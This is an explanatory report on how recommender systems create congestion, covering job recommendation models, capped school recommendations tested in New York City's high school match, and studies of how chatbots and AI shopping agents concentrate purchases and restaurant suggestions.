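A job recommender also needs to decide what makes a vacancy worth recommending to one person. Bied and colleagues argue that it should combine how much the person would like the job with their chance of getting it. In their model, the value of showing somebody a vacancy is

value = *p* × *σ* × ln(1 + e^(*Δ* ÷ *σ*))

where *p* is the chance that an application succeeds, and *σ* is how much people's tastes vary in ways that the system cannot predict. *Δ* is the difference between the job's appeal and the minimum that would make it worth applying. This minimum rises as the chance of success falls, because applications take effort and rejection is unpleasant:

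minimum appeal = constant + (cost of applying and being rejected ÷ *p*)

Suppose *σ* is 1, the constant is 0 and the cost is 0.1. Job A has an appeal of 2 and a 10% chance of success, while job B has an appeal of 1 and a 30% chance. The minimum appeal is 1 for A and 0.33 for B. About 73% of people who see A apply for it, compared with 66% for B. But the value of showing somebody A is 0.13, compared with 0.32 for B. A system that recommended whichever job people were most likely to apply for would wrongly choose A.

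Bied and colleagues tested this idea in two randomised experiments with the French public employment service. In the first, job seekers responded better to recommendations that combined appeal and hiring chances than to those based on only one. The second experiment added two recommenders, one based on predicted applications and one designed to approximate the best ranking under the model. Both got more clicks and applications than the earlier systems. On the study's measure of benefit to job seekers, the recommender that approximated the best ranking did slightly better than the one based on predicted applications and came close to the theoretical best.

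Their model assumes unlimited supply, so crowding does not affect *p*. In practice, if recommending job B widely tripled its applicants and cut each person's chance of success from 30% to 10%, the job's value would fall by almost 80% to 0.07, below that of job A. A competition term with *b* = 1 would give a smaller fall of 67%. The difference arises because a lower chance of success also makes people less willing to apply.

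A system could add competition to this ranking by recalculating *p* as occupancy grows. *Designing labor market recommender systems*, a 2021 paper from the same French project, took a step toward this. According to Mashayekhi and colleagues, its method first predicted scores and then used optimal transport to spread vacancies over job seekers.

A simpler approach is to tell job seekers about the competition and let them decide. *Information About Congestion Redirects Job Search* describes several large experiments on an online job platform. Showing people which vacancies had few or no applicants increased applications to those vacancies by 0.9% to 6.4%. The additional applications were similar in quality to others and did not simply replace applications to busier vacancies. The researchers think this probably made the market more efficient, but they report results for applications, not hires.

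## Evidence from New York City high school applications

Researchers can rerun New York City's high school admissions to see what would have happened if students had applied elsewhere, which they cannot do with a job market, because a central procedure assigns the school places by fixed rules. Chiang and colleagues reran past admissions to work out how widely they could recommend each school programme without causing congestion. They then tested capped recommendations on real applicants.

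### Ranked lists and a central match

New York City has 900 or more high school programmes at about 400 schools. Chalkbeat (2024) reported that in autumn 2024 the city began letting applicants rank as many programmes as they want, instead of at most 12. Each programme ranks its applicants by its own published rules, and a lottery number breaks ties.

The city then runs a procedure called deferred acceptance. Every student first applies to their top choice. Each programme provisionally keeps the highest-priority applicants it has room for and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice. A programme may later drop a student it kept if someone with higher priority applies. Once there are no more rejections, the provisional places become final. A student rejected by a very popular first choice therefore has the same chance at the other programmes on their list as if they had not ranked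 it.

New York City Public Schools' *Chances of an Offer* explains that economists estimated applicants' chances by rerunning the previous year's match 1,000 times, with slightly different applications each time, and counting how often a student with given characteristics got into each programme. The label "High" means about a 99% chance, "Medium" about 50% and "Low" about 1%. These estimates are reliable only if this year's applications resemble last year's, and the city says it does not know how the tool will change what families apply for.

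### When a 99% chance stops being 99%

Suppose a programme has 100 places. In a normal year, 60 high-priority students apply and all get in, and the other 40 places go to lower-priority students. The tool correctly gives every high-priority student a "High" chance, because 40 more of them could apply without any being rejected. A recommender then suggests the programme to 500 other high-priority students, and 20% of them apply. Now 160 high-priority students are competing for 100 places, so their chance falls to about 63%, even though each recommendation would have been good advice if nobody else had received it.

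Chiang and colleagues call this recommendation-induced congestion. In the example, capping recommendations at 200 would prevent it, because about 40 extra students would apply and the programme has room for them. If the city accepted an 80% chance of admission instead, the programme could have 125 high-priority applicants, which allows 325 recommendations.

Simple division is enough here because there is only one programme. In the real match, students rejected by one programme then compete for places at others, and a student with several recommendations may follow only one. Setting the caps therefore requires simulating the whole match.

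### Recommendations without caps

The simulations used the applications of 72,197 students from the 2024–25 admissions cycle. Chiang and colleagues wanted to help students from 240 middle schools that had sent few students to high-performing high schools. They selected 56 programmes at schools with a graduation rate of at least 95% and adequate ratings for safety and college readiness. A student qualified for a programme if it was within 45 minutes of home, the tool rated their chance as "High", and fewer than 2% of students from their middle school already went there. About 11,500 students qualified for at least one programme.

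In the uncapped version, students received recommendations for every programme they qualified for. Each simulated student had a fixed probability of adding one of these programmes to the top of their real list. The acceptance rate for "High" applicants fell below 80% at 7 of the 56 programmes when 20% of students did so, and at 15 when 50% did.

Most programmes could therefore absorb the extra applicants, but many students followed the advice to programmes that could not. At 20%, only 70% of the students who applied to a recommended programme got in. At 50%, only 45% did. (These figures leave out students who got into something they had ranked higher.)

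The advice worked least well for students with the fewest options. When 20% followed it, 91.3% of applicants who qualified for at least five programmes got into the recommended one they had chosen, compared with 51.6% of those who qualified for only one. Students with several options spread out across them, while those with one option tend to live near one another and all apply to the same programme. Bronx Latin was the only Bronx school in the simulation, and 1,304 students qualified for no other programme.

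Standard lists would have caused far more congestion than personal recommendations. When the simulation recommended all nearby programmes to everyone at the chosen middle schools, whatever their chances of admission, 41 of the 56 programmes rejected more than half of the recommended applicants, compared with five under uncapped personal recommendations. *When Do Informational Interventions Work?*, by Cohodes, Corcoran and colleagues, reports an earlier trial in 473 New York middle schools that dealt with this problem by listing about 25 programmes of varying selectivity and advising students to apply to a mixture.

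### Setting caps by simulation

Ideally, the system would solve this problem:

maximise the number of students matched to programmes they qualify for

subject to: acceptance rate of "High" applicants ≥ *L* at every programme

where *L* is a target such as 80% or 95%. The system chooses which qualifying students to send to which programmes. But to solve the problem directly, it would have to know what every applicant was going to put on their list. Chiang and colleagues therefore split the task in two.

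They first set the caps, using the previous year's applications:

1. Start with a cap for each programme equal to the number of students who qualify for it.
2. Allocate recommendations within the caps, simulate which students follow them, and rerun the match.
3. Lower each programme's cap to the largest value at which its acceptance rate meets the target.
4. Repeat until no cap changes.

The repetition is necessary because lowering one cap can increase crowding elsewhere. A student who no longer gets a recommendation for programme A may follow one for programme B instead. Simulated matches also vary by chance, so the researchers used a version of the procedure that can raise a cap again if it has fallen too far. Setting caps for 56 programmes took about 24 hours.

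When the new applicants arrive, the system allocates recommendations within these caps so as to maximise

sum over students of √(number of recommendations the student gets)

The square root spreads recommendations over more students, because a student's first recommendation adds 1 to the sum, the second 0.41 and the third 0.32. Suppose programmes A and B can each be recommended once, and Quinn qualifies for both but Rosa only for A. Recommending both to Quinn gives a sum of 1.41, while recommending A to Rosa and B to Quinn gives 2. Chiang and colleagues prove that any other function that always increases, but by less with each extra recommendation, gives the same set of best allocations.

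### The guarantee and its assumptions

Under certain assumptions, the method guarantees that

expected matches ≥ *L* × the most that any allocation within safe caps could achieve

Caps are safe if the allocation the method produces within them meets the acceptance target at every programme. With a 95% target, the method therefore gets at least 95% of the best possible result.

The proof shows that the procedure finds the largest safe caps for all programmes at once, so these caps permit any allocation that other safe caps would. Within the caps, spreading recommendations over many students maximises the number who follow one, because extra recommendations to the same student have diminishing returns. The number of matches can't exceed the number of students who follow a recommendation, and the caps ensure that at least a fraction *L* of those students get in.

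The proof assumes that students put the recommended programme first and would never apply to such programmes without a recommendation, though Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that many do. It also assumes that raising the cap at one programme never increases congestion at another. This could fail in a real match, because an extra student at programme A may displace somebody who then takes a place at programme B. Finally, the proof requires a test that correctly shows whether each programme meets its target on average, but the researchers relied on single simulated matches. The guarantee is a good reason to expect the method to work well, but it does not firmly limit how badly the method could do in New York.

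### What the caps changed

The table compares three ways of allocating recommendations, with a target acceptance rate of 80%. "Most recommendations" uses the caps but maximises the total number of recommendations instead of the sum of square roots.

| Share who follow | Allocation | Recommendations | Students who get any | Applicants accepted | Students matched to a recommended programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
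| 20% | No caps | 26,325 | 11,417 | 70% | 1,597 |
| 20% | Caps, most recommendations | 16,175 | 7,838 | 98% | 1,520 |
| 20% | Caps, spread over students | 16,175 | 9,804 | 89% | 1,744 |
| 50% | No caps | 26,325 | 11,417 | 45% | 2,589 |
| 50% | Caps, most recommendations | 7,022 | 4,608 | 92% | 2,130 |
| 50% | Caps, spread over students | 7,021 | 6,227 | 80% | 2,515 |

Caps with spreading produced 9% more matches than no caps when 20% of students followed the advice, but 3% fewer when 50% did. The main benefit was fewer rejections. At 50% uptake, the figures imply that recommended programmes rejected roughly 3,200 applicants without caps and 600 with caps and spreading.

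A rejection matters less here than in a job market, because the student moves on to their next choice. But it does real harm if a student relies on a "High" programme as a safe option and lists too few others. The city also insisted on avoiding rejections because they could make families lose trust in the estimates.

Spreading recommendations made the results more equal between students. With the same 16,175 recommendations, it reached 25% more students than maximising total recommendations did. Among students who qualified for only one programme, the acceptance rate rose from 51.6% without caps to 76.2%. Bronx Latin took 25 students from neighbourhoods where nobody qualified for any other programme, compared with nine when the system maximised the total. Chiang and colleagues do not report how evenly recommendations were spread across programmes, using a measure such as the effective number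 of items.

The number of places stayed the same, so some students who gained places displaced others. With caps and spreading, when 20% followed the advice, the average acceptance rate for "Medium" applicants at these programmes fell from 63.8% to 49.0%. About 86% of the students who gained places came from families poor enough to qualify for free or cheaper school lunches, but so did 76% of those who lost places.

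### A trial with 1,266 applicants

Chiang and colleagues tested capped recommendations in the 2025–26 admissions cycle, after publicly registering their plan in *Nudges for high school applications* (Chiang and Garg, 2025). The trial covered students who had opened an application but not submitted it. They randomly assigned about half of the middle schools to receive no recommendations. In the other schools, either half or all of the eligible applicants received them.

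Parents of the treated students got an email listing nearby high-performing programmes where their child had a "High" chance. The researchers were more cautious than in the simulations, using only 15 programmes, none in the Bronx, and setting the caps to keep acceptance at 95% or more even if 40% of students followed the advice. They ran the same allocation for the control students, without sending the emails, to find out what those students would have been recommended.

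| Outcome | Emails (444 students) | No emails (822 students) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked a recommended programme | 16.4% | 10.5% | 0.011 |
| Matched to a recommended programme | 5.6% | 3.3% | 0.071 |
| Ranked any of the 15 programmes | 36.5% | 29.6% | 0.10 |
| Matched to any of the 15 programmes | 8.3% | 6.3% | 0.34 |

The emails clearly led more students to apply to the recommended programmes. The evidence that more students got places there is weaker, since it rests on 25 matches in one group and 27 in the other. Treated students also didn't end up at detectably better schools overall. The average graduation rate at their schools was 0.27 percentage points higher, which could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.68).

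No treated student was rejected by a recommended programme, but only 25 were considered for a place at one, because most of those who ranked one got into a programme they preferred. If the true rejection rate had been 5%, the chance of seeing no rejections among 25 students would have been about 28%.

The trial also compared capped recommendations with no recommendations, rather than with uncapped ones. The caps hardly changed the emails, since treated students qualified for an average of 1.65 programmes and received recommendations for 1.60. The trial therefore provides evidence that families will follow this kind of advice, but the evidence for the caps comes from the simulations.

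Recommendations may also reach students who weren't sent them. At schools where half of the eligible students got emails, the other half were about 8 percentage points more likely than students at schools with no emails to rank a programme they would have been recommended (*p* = 0.044). This could reflect chance or other differences between the schools. But if families do pass recommendations on, anyone setting a cap on the number of emails will underestimate how many people apply.

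In a follow-up survey, the most common reason families gave for not applying was that the programme did not match the student's interests. Chiang and colleagues suggest that accounting for these interests could also reduce congestion by sending students with different interests to different programmes.

### How far the advice could go

To estimate the largest effect advice could have, Chiang and colleagues recalculated the caps as if every student followed it, with a target acceptance rate of 95%. With the same 15 programmes and 2024–25 applications, 873 of the 4,982 eligible students would have matched to a programme they qualified for, compared with the 42 who actually did. Under the model, matching more than 873 would mean rejecting too many other students with "High" chances, unless the schools added places.

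Caps also go out of date. When the researchers recalculated them with 2025–26 applications, the new caps had a correlation of 0.945 with the old ones but differed by an average of 48 recommendations, against an average cap of 144. Four of the 15 caps fell to zero because those programmes could no longer accept 95% of "High" applicants, even without further recommendations. The simulator reproduced 98.2% of the matches in the year it was built for, but only 88.6% in the next. A system that uses last year's data therefore needs caps well below the calculated limits.

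Evidence from other school systems is mixed. *Perceived Ability and School Choices* (Bobba, Frisancho and Pariguana, 2026) reports a trial in Mexico City that gave some applicants feedback on their academic performance, then uses a model to estimate the effect of giving it to everyone. Feedback for everyone would match students to schools more efficiently, but congestion would make the results less fair. *Spillover and Congestion Effects of Large-Scale Information Interventions* (Allende, Neilson and Ochoa, 2025) studies personal guidance given to applicants across entire local markets in Chile. Fewer students went without a place, and there was no harmful congestion. Advice on this scale may be safe without caps if it leads applicants to schools with spare places, whereas the New York emails recommended programmes that were often already full.

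## Chatbots and AI shopping agents as recommenders

Many people now ask a chatbot which phone to buy or where to eat. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia et al., 2026) cites an estimate that product and service recommendations made up about 2% of ChatGPT conversations in 2025. Shopping agents also make the purchase. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of Amazon's Buy for Me, which buys products from other companies' websites when a customer asks it to.

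Chatbots and AI shopping agents run on language models, which learn from large amounts of text. A chatbot normally answers each user without access to what it has recommended to others, so it recommends items as if supply were unlimited, just as a conventional recommender does. But its recommendations may concentrate on a few items for different reasons, because it doesn't start from a platform's table of choices.

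### Preferences learned from text

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* that some companies use language models only to describe items or users to a conventional recommender. That recommender can then develop popularity bias in the usual way. When the language model picks the items itself, its choices depend on how often and how favourably people have written about each item. *Behavior-Mining, Generative Conversations, and Collaborative Advisory* (2026) warns that web text covers famous tourist attractions too heavily, so chatbots may add to the crowds there.

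Language models also capture more about items than about individual tastes. *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (Hu, 2025) tested dozens of models, including GPT-4o-mini and versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2, on film and shopping data. The good ones picked out the item most similar to a given one about 55% of the time. They succeeded only 13% of the time when they had to match users with items as a trained vector model would. A model that can't tell two users apart will tend to give them the same recommendations.

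It is less clear that language models favour popular items more than conventional systems do. In *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations*, Di Palma, Biancofiore and colleagues (2025) gave users' film, music and book histories to ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 and asked for 50 recommendations each. They concluded that ChatGPT-4 matched or beat conventional recommenders while balancing novelty and diversity. However, they left out any recommended title missing from their datasets, and both models are now several generations old. Lichtenberg and colleagues (2024) also found less popularity bias in a language model than in collaborative filtering.

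Further training can concentrate a model's recommendations on fewer items even as it improves accuracy. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) reports results for a small language model that answered recommendation requests from Reddit. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, raised the share of correct items in its top 20 from 30% to 44% for popular items and from 9.6% to 11.8% for obscure ones. But the number of different items the model recommended fell from 5,158 to 3,566.

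### What shopping agents buy

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop to test agents based on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They showed each agent eight real products from one category and asked it to buy one for "a typical person". They repeated this 1,000 times in each of eight categories, shuffling the products' positions.

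If the agents had chosen at random, each product would have received 12.5% of the purchases. Claude Sonnet 4 bought one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while the other two agents bought it about 25% of the time. The agents never chose the Amazon Basics or Arrow staplers.

The favourites also changed when Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final one. The most frequently bought office lamp and toilet paper both changed, and another Fitbit watch lost about 25 percentage points of market share. The products were the same before and after the update.

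The experiment probably overstates how much agents would concentrate real purchases, because real customers have different needs and budgets. When Allouah and colleagues told the agents that the user was price-sensitive, the agents gave price much more weight. Also, all three models are from 2025, so the market shares are weak evidence of what current agents would buy.

The more lasting concern is that agents can create a feedback loop through reviews. In another experiment, Allouah and colleagues varied the number of reviews at random and fitted a formula in which a product's chance of being bought is proportional to

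appeal × (number of reviews)^*c*

where appeal covers everything else about the product. This is a popularity penalty in reverse. The estimates of *c* were 0.42 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.74 for GPT-4.1.

If one agent makes all the purchases and reviews build up in proportion to sales, long-run sales are proportional to appeal^(1 ÷ (1 − *c*)). A product with twice the appeal of another would sell about three times as much if the agent were Claude Sonnet 4, four times as much with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 14 times as much with GPT-4.1. These figures extrapolate well beyond the range the experiment tested, but they show how the effect of a moderate preference for well-reviewed products could grow.

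### Restaurants that chatbots never mention

Two audits counted how many real restaurants chatbots leave out. In *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, Chen, Weng and Moro (2026) sent five models nearly a million queries about 304 neighbourhoods in five US cities. They wrote the queries for 320 imaginary users who differed in age, income, sex and whether they lived locally. On average, a model never mentioned 94.2% of the restaurants in a neighbourhood. The share was lower for the newest models tested, but still 91.1% for GPT-6 Luna and 90.4% for Gemini-3.8-flash. Giving GPT-6 Luna web search did not reduce its share.

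A chatbot can name only a few places at a time, so it has to leave many out. A second test therefore gave the models a list of 100 real restaurants in each neighbourhood and asked them to choose ten for each of the 320 users. That makes 3,200 choices, or 32 per restaurant on average, so random choices would almost certainly include every restaurant. But the average model never chose 41.5% of the restaurants, and nearly a fifth were missed by all five models. If the models had left out restaurants independently, all five would have missed only about 1%.

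*LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) argues that demand from AI agents could be unusually uniform because leading models learn from overlapping text and are designed and trained in similar ways.

The models did not simply favour the busiest restaurants. The restaurants they recommended to the highest-income users had 37% fewer visits than those they recommended to the lowest-income users. Chen and colleagues' simulation suggests that following the models' advice would move customers from chains to independent restaurants. A penalty on past popularity might therefore miss much of the concentration, as it would have with the SVD model in the DVD experiment.

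Pitenin (2026), in *Invisible to the Machine*, listed 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars in two areas of Bali and asked GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Perplexity Sonar for recommendations. The 96 questions covered eight kinds of customer, such as families and late-night groups. Across 2,208 answers, the chatbots never recommended 85.6% of the venues. (Norly, which funded and conducted the study, has a commercial interest in the subject.)

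They spread their recommendations fairly widely among the venues they did recommend. The most recommended venue received only 1.9% of recommendations, so the effective number of items was at least 53. Even so, that venue appeared in roughly one in five answers about its area, so if 1,000 visitors asked about the area on the same day, about 200 would hear about it.

Concentration also depends on the questions people ask. *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) tested 150 varied, specific questions from imaginary buyers in one industry. The answers mentioned brands 751 times, covering 530 different brands. The effective number of brands was about 330, and the top ten received only 9.3% of mentions. More general questions about a product category produced much more concentrated answers.

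### How often two people get the same answer

Two people who ask a chatbot the same question will rarely get identical lists of recommendations. Communicate Online's *AI brand recommendations vary, marketers warned on tracking tools* describes a study by the software company SparkToro in which 600 volunteers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search a dozen questions. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*, ChatGPT and Google each had less than a 1 in 100 chance of giving the same list of brands twice.

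A chatbot can give users different lists while recommending only a few items overall. Suppose it always picks three restaurants at random from the same ten. Two users have only a 1 in 120 chance of getting the same three, but all the recommendations still go to those ten restaurants. Randomness helps a little compared with always naming the same three, but the effective number of items can't rise above 10.

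Partial overlap between answers is more informative. In September 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews 117 real shopping questions, three times each and without logging in. To measure the overlap between two answers, they divided the number of products in both by the number in either. The last column shows how many products two lists of five would share at that level of overlap.

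| System | Average overlap between repeated answers | Products in common, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.178 | 1.5 |
| Gemini | 0.287 | 2.2 |
| AI Overviews | 0.421 | 3.0 |

The true overlap is higher, because the researchers counted different names for the same product as different products. The test also repeated questions from users with no history, so it doesn't show how much personal information would change the answers.

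Chatbots from different companies also give overlapping recommendations. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) found an overlap of about 0.35 between the brands recommended by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. This is higher than ChatGPT's overlap with itself in the other test, probably partly because brands are broader than individual products. If shoppers use different companies' chatbots, they may therefore spread out somewhat across items, but many will still get the same suggestions.

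### When the same answer does harm

If every agent buys the same stapler, the manufacturer can usually make more, so there is no congestion. Customers lose nothing if it is the best stapler for the price. Concentration may still harm rival manufacturers, and eventually customers if competition weakens.

The mock shop results suggest that quality explains only part of the concentration. Claude Sonnet 4 was about five times as likely to buy a product in the middle of the top row as the same product in the bottom right corner. When eight products were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 29% of the time and GPT-4.1 15%. The Gemini update also changed the favourites although the products stayed the same, so the old and new favourites can't both have been the best choice.

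Restaurants have limited seats, so sending everyone to the same place can do harm even if it is the best one. The Bali study also gives reason to doubt that chatbots find the best restaurants. Venues with their own website had almost twice the odds of appearing in an answer, after accounting for other differences, while star ratings had no clear effect. Ratings mattered only for which recommended venue came first. Sending some customers to venues the chatbots overlooked might therefore reduce quality only slightly.

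Rented flats are a more extreme case, because each usually goes to one household, as a job vacancy usually goes to one applicant. An agent that can apply in seconds may worsen the crowding, because the effort of applying no longer discourages people with little chance of success.

### A shared count of who goes where

To use a competition term, a chatbot company would have to count each item's occupancy across all its conversations, and ideally across other companies' conversations too. A limited search of research papers found no system or proposal that does this, but there could be one in company documents or in the technical standards for shopping agents.

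The systems that come closest to modelling competition for items use information from a single organisation. *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* (2026) describes a shopping agent by Liu and Chen that accounts for a retailer's stock. *Dynamic Service Recommendation with Congestion-Dependent Joining* uses the current queues on one platform. In New York, Chiang and colleagues could simulate congestion because all the applications go through a single match.

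A company could start with only its own count. Suppose two chatbots have equal numbers of users and give restaurants the same scores. If 40 people are going to restaurant A and 20 to restaurant B, each chatbot's count is only 20 for A and 10 for B. With *b* = 1, halving both counts doubles both restaurants' values, so their ranking stays the same. The soft version therefore works with a partial count if that count covers the same share of every restaurant's customers.

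An occupancy cap has to count the customers sent by every chatbot company. If two companies each cap a 40-seat restaurant at 40 customers, 80 could arrive. A soft cap also fails if the companies favour different restaurants, because a chatbot that has sent few people to a restaurant may treat it as quiet when a rival has already filled it.

Even one company would find counting difficult. It would have to recognise different names for the same item, and errors can change the results. When Pitenin corrected mistakes in matching venue names, an apparent advantage for venues listed in the Foursquare database disappeared. The company would also have to estimate how many people follow its advice. Pitenin cites a study in which an AI recommendation raised searches for a brand by only 4.3 percentage points among people who had not previously shown interest. An agent that makes bookings doesn't need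 this estimate for its own users, because it has a record of what it booked.

Stock levels, bookings and prices could have some of the same effect without companies sharing their counts. A restaurant's booking system shows an agent when no tables are left, which works like a cap. A landlord or hotel with many enquiries can raise its price, and the agents in the mock shop did respond to prices. By the fitted formula, a 10% price increase cut a product's odds of being bought by 14% to 19%. A label saying that only a few were left lowered the odds by 29% with Gemini 2.5 Flash but had no clear effect with the other two models. Stock labels and prices also don't show how many other agents are about to choose the same item.

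Agents might instead try to predict where others will go. The El Farol bar problem shows why this is difficult. Each person wants to go only if the bar won't be too crowded, but if everyone predicts a quiet night, everyone goes. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) found that agents based on language models coordinated no better than people or simple rules. Using different models may not help either. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), AI agents competed for scarce shared resources, and greater diversity among the models made overload worse.
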